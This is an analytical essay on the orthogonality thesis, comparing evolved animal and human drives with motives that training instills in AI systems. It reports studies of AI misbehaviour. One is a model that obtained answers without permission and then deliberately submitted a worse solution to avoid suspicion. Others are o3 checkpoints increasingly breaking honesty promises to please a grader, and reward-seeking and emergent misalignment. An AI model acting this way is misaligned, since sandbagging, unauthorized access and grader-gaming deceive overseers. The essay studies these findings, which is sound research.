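An intelligent alien would have no ancestors in common with voles or people, but it might still share many of their concerns. Bostrom thinks it would not be very surprising if the alien had motives related to food, air, temperature, saving energy, injury, disease, predators, reproduction and protecting its young. If its species were social, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. Bostrom is guessing at what natural selection would favour elsewhere, and he does so to contrast the alien with an artificial mind, which "need not care intrinsically about any of those things".

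The same general motive can still have very different objects. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where a giant insect-like monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed that an alien would find her attractive, even though it evolved separately from humans. The alien would probably want a mate, but one of its own kind. Whether its goals count as close to ours therefore depends on whether we compare the general motive or its object.

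The overlap is greater among mammals. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values combine values shared by mammals with human thinking and several thousand years of culture. They rely on work by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who identify seven emotional systems in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend mainly on old brain regions below the cortex. Panksepp holds that species differ more in the cortex's higher abilities than in these deeper regions.

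If that is right, mammals with very different levels of intelligence share the same basic emotional systems, so intelligence has not replaced them with something new. That counts against the convergence thesis. But the same finding also makes mammalian drives look much less varied, since prairie voles, elephants and humans would all have the same seven systems, with different strengths and targets.

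Seven broad categories can make almost any set of animals look alike, though. "Care" covers both a mother elephant and a vole that ignores its pups until someone puts them in front of it. Mammals are also close relatives, so octopuses or insect colonies, which Armstrong mentions in a footnote, would be a harder test. Sarma and Hay accept the orthogonality thesis and do not take the shared systems as evidence against it. They see no reason to expect an arbitrary AI to have values like ours. They suggest starting an AI with a rough model of mammalian values, which it could refine by watching how people behave.

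The philosopher Nick Land, by contrast, uses the biological origin of values to argue against orthogonality. He claims that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. In his view, the only final goals that matter are basic drives such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, and the greatest of these is to become more intelligent. He argues that a mind pursuing this goal would outcompete any mind tied to a different one.

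Land's argument confuses why a drive evolved with what the animal wants. A vole huddling with its partner isn't trying to leave descendants, and neither is a hungry animal when it eats. Natural selection is not an agent, so it has no final goal for the vole's attachment to serve. Darwin gives examples of drives that persist after they have become useless. A caged squirrel pats nuts that it cannot eat, as if to bury them. A goose with clipped wings set off on foot at migration time, on a journey of probably more than a thousand miles. Walking that far was a poor way to survive, which suggests that survival was not all the goose wanted.

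Land's "never" is also too strong. A foot fetish looks more like a by-product of sexual desire than an exaggerated version of something useful. He may still be right about most drives, which would give the narrow-band objection some support, because nearly all natural final goals would then descend from things that once helped animals survive and reproduce. His separate claim about competition depends on whether anything like natural selection acts on AI systems.

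### Intelligence and moral motivation

Evidence from animals and people might also show whether moral motivation develops along with intelligence. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's proposal that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If he is right, removing an AI's moral sensitivity might also damage its general intelligence. Railton claims only that moral abilities might come with general intelligence by default, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

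Dung reports the deficits without giving their size. The large studies of psychopathy and intelligence found only a slight negative correlation overall, which makes it hard to believe that a lack of moral feeling impairs general intelligence much. Psychopaths could still have narrower problems, such as difficulty learning from punishment, that an intelligence test would miss.

Dung's main answer is that understanding morality differs from caring about it. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider its goal, but it would have no more reason to change it than Gandhi had to take the pill. This is a good reply to anyone who infers moral goals from moral understanding, but it is less decisive if Railton means that a mind needs to care about others to learn well. Dung accepts that orthogonality could be undermined by showing that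 certain goals are necessary for acquiring certain abilities, and leaves open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence can develop under a wide variety of goals.

An obvious objection is that people do reflect on their final goals and change them. Dung offers two replies, and both cause problems for the evolved diversity argument. The first is that humans' final goals may be basic biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. But if those are our only final goals, most of the variety in Armstrong's survey is not variety in final goals. The second is that intelligence and final goals might be orthogonal in AI but not in humans. This protects the orthogonality thesis by making evidence from humans less relevant to it.

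### The birds with correct nests

Imagined creatures can have drives that no known animal has. In the dialogue from If Anyone Builds It, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two birds belong to an intelligent species that evolved to care about having a prime number of stones in its nests. Thirteen stones feel correct to them and nine feel incorrect. One bird hopes that aliens would eventually see what they were missing. A civilisation able to travel between the stars could put the right number of stones in every nest with a tiny share of its resources, so it would only need to care a little.

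The other bird answers that the aliens would not care even that much. They could work out which nests the birds call correct, just as they could learn to predict which jokes the birds find funny, but they would not want to build the nests or hear the jokes. If they gave themselves new goals, they would choose ones that suited the goals they already had. Their indifference would not show that the birds were mistaken about nests, any more than an alien without a sense of humour would show that no joke is funny.

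Because the birds are invented, they cannot show that natural selection would ever produce such a drive, but they illustrate how some drives may be much more likely to evolve than others. The sceptical bird thinks a sense of humour came from an unusual series of evolutionary accidents that would rarely happen again, whereas the love and friendship it hopes to find in other species seem simpler. On this view, evolved minds may vary a good deal but should still share some important motives. Even the invented birds, which could have been given any goals, build nests, enjoy seed and hope to make friends.

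## Are AI systems inside the range of evolved motives?

The narrow-band objection assumes that AI systems fall outside the range of evolved minds, because engineers make them by a different process. But today's best-known systems learned most of what they know from human writing, and they may have acquired human motives from it too. If so, people are a better guide to AI than the objection implies. This would still give the orthogonality thesis little support, because people provide examples only of human goals.

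### Values learned from text

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On his account, a living thing dies unless it keeps finding food and avoiding harm, so natural selection gave animals internal signals that steer them away from fatal mistakes. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Animals learn mostly about what matters for their survival, so their knowledge and values evolved together. This is plausible and helps to explain why the motives of evolved minds would fall within a narrow band, but we can't yet conclude anything about machines from it.

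Language models are relevant here because they learn by predicting human text. Most published writing condemns murder, so a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word like "wrong". Heylighen applies this to the paperclip story, arguing that a model designing a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because hardly anything in its training text makes that a plausible next step.

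That is probably right for ordinary requests. But human writing also includes propaganda, crime novels and the memoirs of murderers, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue those too. Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it applies here. Heylighen himself notes that a model's answers to different prompts can imply different and even inconsistent values. If one model can express many sets of values with the same abilities, it looks more like an example of orthogonality than an exception to it, although all the values come from the human range.

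Heylighen also holds that language models have no drives of their own. An AI does not maintain itself as a body does, and it would do nothing to restore its power if the electricity failed. Its goals come from its users. Developers and customers select AI for usefulness, which makes it more likely to flatter people than to compete with them.

But organisms came to have drives through metabolism, and a machine might get them in another way. Heylighen describes one when he compares natural selection to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If selection could give animals a taste for sugar, reward could give a model a lasting tendency to seek whatever earned it reward. Heylighen would call this an "acquired preference" and not an inherent value, but an acquired preference can still guide a model when its user wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer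 and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a case from the AI company Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. Presumably without any user asking for this, a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Heylighen ends his argument with the frame problem, which is that no agent can check everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything. Heylighen thinks a rich mixture of values provides the filter, and that an agent with one rigid goal would lack it. He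 rejects instrumental convergence for the same reason, since nobody could list every obstacle to making paperclips, from termites to sunspots.

Chess is an awkward example for him, because programs whose only goal is to win beat every human player. They cannot examine 10^88 sequences either, so they learn which positions look promising. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn which actions tend to lead to more paperclips, and it would only have to deal with the most likely obstacles. The frame problem shows that a capable agent needs shortcuts, but it doesn't show that those shortcuts must be moral or even human.

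Heylighen makes a good case that language models start out close to human values, but he does not show that they must stay close when developers train them further.

### Drives that no human has

The few drives that people share can lead them to aims as different as saving the world and setting a record for sitting in iced water. Culture accounts for much of the difference. An AI that learned from human culture might also take its goals from that culture. If so, its values would not match those of any typical person, but they would still fall somewhere in the wide human range. An AI might need to learn from an alien culture to acquire thoroughly alien goals.

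Developers can also design a reward that nothing in nature resembles. For example, a developer could build a machine with a general curiosity and add a reward for whenever the developer's bank balance goes up. Nobody is born with a drive to increase a particular stranger's bank balance, or to get a high score in Pac-Man. People who care a great deal about the score usually do so for pride or fun, whereas a machine could have a drive for the score itself.

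Someone who expects AI goals to stay near human ones can reply that a drive like this would have little influence. Agents learn poorly from game scores alone in complicated environments, so developers may have to add general motives such as curiosity or the wish to have an effect on the world. If an agent learns mostly from those motives, they may also explain most of its behavior after training. Making a powerful learner pursue paperclips might then be about as hard as making it pursue human welfare, and a failed attempt at either might produce an agent that mainly seeks power.

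This is a serious objection to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, but it does not show that AI systems fall within the human range of motives. An agent with curiosity and a desire for power, but no hunger, affection or shame, would be less like a typical human than any sociopath is.

Trained agents also pick up goals that nobody designed. Højmark and colleagues describe a video-game agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead, which had worked just as well during training. The closest natural parallel may be Darwin's goose, which walked in the direction of its migration. The agent was too simple to reveal anything about intelligent minds, but it shows that training can produce an aim that serves no biological purpose.

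### Selection without biology

Even if AI systems lie outside the biological band, competition could confine them to a band of their own. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But it denies that a system could keep improving itself and remain devoted to something as trivial as paperclips. It predicts that, among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence for its own sake will win. This is a version of Land's claim that the drive for more intelligence beats every other goal.

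The essay mainly argues that a paperclip maximiser is at a disadvantage against a rival that simply values capability. The maximiser has to hold on to its idea of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes, and it has to refuse any improvement that would make its motives more flexible. The essay also points out that human drives have broadened as people have put their intelligence to new uses, so that an urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the cosmos. But people's goals have broadened in many directions, including monastic life and chess, which is poor evidence that intelligence itself becomes the goal.

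The disadvantage of an awkward goal matters only if the competition lasts long enough. Suppose a paperclip maximiser starts with ten times its rival's resources, and its goal makes it lose 1% of that lead every month. The rival catches up when 0.99^n = 0.1, which takes about 229 months, or 19 years. The leader could do a lot in that time to stop its rival. The essay calls this kind of early victory the strongest objection to its view. It argues that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself and watch for new threats, so it would still need to become more intelligent. That is true, but the ruler could want intelligence as a means of making paperclips. The essay answers that such motives would hold up less well under reflection, but there is little evidence for this so far.

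A commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence at all. Ants are very successful without much of it, and small programs that replicate using few resources and copy useful code from each other might outcompete more intelligent ones.

Even if the essay were right about competition, it would not refute the strong form, which concerns what a designer who understood minds thoroughly could build. Competition affects which minds survive afterwards. The essay's argument is much more damaging to the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent.

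Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that selection will give AI systems familiar motives, making them selfish and hungry for power. He reasoned that they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, they pass on their features to later systems, and some do better than others. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs meet the same conditions, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce and mostly choose gentle ones. Selection by people favours whatever those people want, so it need not produce the selfishness that blind selection tends to favour.

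By this standard AI is still domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people have bred vicious dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they could "go feral", and Hendrycks's prediction might come true.

Competition between companies might still weaken the breeders' good intentions. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, replies that airlines compete fiercely yet have become much safer because passengers demand it. But breeders can only select for behavior that can be observed, and while everyone notices a plane crash, a customer may never notice that an AI has cheated or told them what they wanted to hear.

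*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) distinguishes training in which rewards reflect human judgement from training in a sandbox, an artificial environment that rewards finishing the task in every situation. People design the sandbox but do not assess each action in it, so sandbox training is closer to blind selection than dog breeding is.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that the AI would already have to be selfish to do this, and its selfishness is what the argument was meant to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but an unwanted trait can also spread without concealment.

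### What training does to motives

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how reinforcement learning can spread traits that nobody rewarded. They arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit a trait unchanged, it says:

change in the trait's average = Cov(trait, success) / average success

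Cov, the covariance, measures how far the trait and success go together. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, the program that scores them, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the others. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing this by the average success rate of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the share of answers mentioning the grader rises from 50% to 60%. After two more rounds at the same success rates, it reaches 77%. Mentioning the grader may not have helped the answers succeed, since it might just be a habit that goes with good answers. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models by a common method of reinforcement learning, their equation closely matched the changes they measured.

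The equation applies to any trait, so it does not by itself predict convergence. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rewarded attempts spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind can be reinforced up to 100 times, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With 100 kinds of task, the trick's limit falls to 10 and the habit's stays at 1,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

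Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether real models seek reward. A reward-seeking model is hard to distinguish from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the two behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, one on each of two sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

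| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, while the models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later version was not simply more easily swayed by documents. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

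It is hard to say whether this motive lies outside the human range. Students also work for marks, but their marks bring praise or a job, and a scoring program's approval brings nothing similar. As with the alien on the magazine cover, a familiar-looking motive has an unfamiliar object. The experiment also does not show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or for another reason, such as avoiding changes to its goals, so it is weak evidence of a new final goal.

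The o3 result is better evidence about statistical independence. Later versions of o3 had more training in useful abilities and also sided more with the grader, so ability and apparent reward-seeking rose together in this training run. The same training may have produced both, so this doesn't show that intelligence caused the change in motive. A convergence theorist would need to show that models made more capable in some other way also come to seek reward.

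Højmark and colleagues report signs of reward-seeking in models from several developers, which suggests some convergence among systems trained in similar ways. However, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally. Models could behave similarly during training and still have different final goals.

Another experiment shows how far the same kind of model can vary. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model score each of its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used that score as the reward in training. Zhong did this 60 times, using two versions of the question that asked for the score. The runs began with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, but all ended somewhat differently. One model became a party loyalist, another professed love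 for the universe, another called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another praised its own answers as worth full marks.

Most of these characters could appear in human writing, so the experiment mainly shows variation inside the human range. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a model's description of itself is not a final goal. Many of the models also answered "Yes" to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings are hard to interpret.

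Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to be truthful, fair and willing to accept correction, using realistic situations in areas such as health and education. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered. OpenAI also mentions research in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, led it to misbehave more widely. Fairly narrow training can apparently push the same kind of model towards good or bad conduct, which fits the orthogonality thesis.

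But people behave in both good and bad ways. The way these changes spread also suggests that a model's values are linked, perhaps because they are linked in the writing it learned from. If so, a model that was malicious about code and kind about everything else might be harder to produce than one that was consistently kind or consistently malicious. That would be a problem for the strong form, at least with present methods.

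### Better evidence from a small sample

Results like these are more direct evidence about AI goals than findings about orangutans or voles, because the models come from the training process that people are worried about. Researchers can also compare saved versions of one model, or train two copies that differ only in their beliefs, whereas they can't rerun the evolution of elephants under different selection pressures.

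The sample is still narrow. All these language models learned from human text first, and most of the experiments then used some kind of reinforcement learning. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* holds that a model's final motives depend both on what training rewards and on which patterns were likely beforehand. Human text makes human patterns likely from the start. A system that learned mostly in simulated worlds, without human text, would start with different likely patterns, and the party loyalists and conscientious assistants might never appear.

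A more direct test of the strong form would be to train a capable model to pursue a goal that does not appear in human writing, then measure whether its planning got worse. The experiments on o3 and the self-rewarding models were designed for other purposes.
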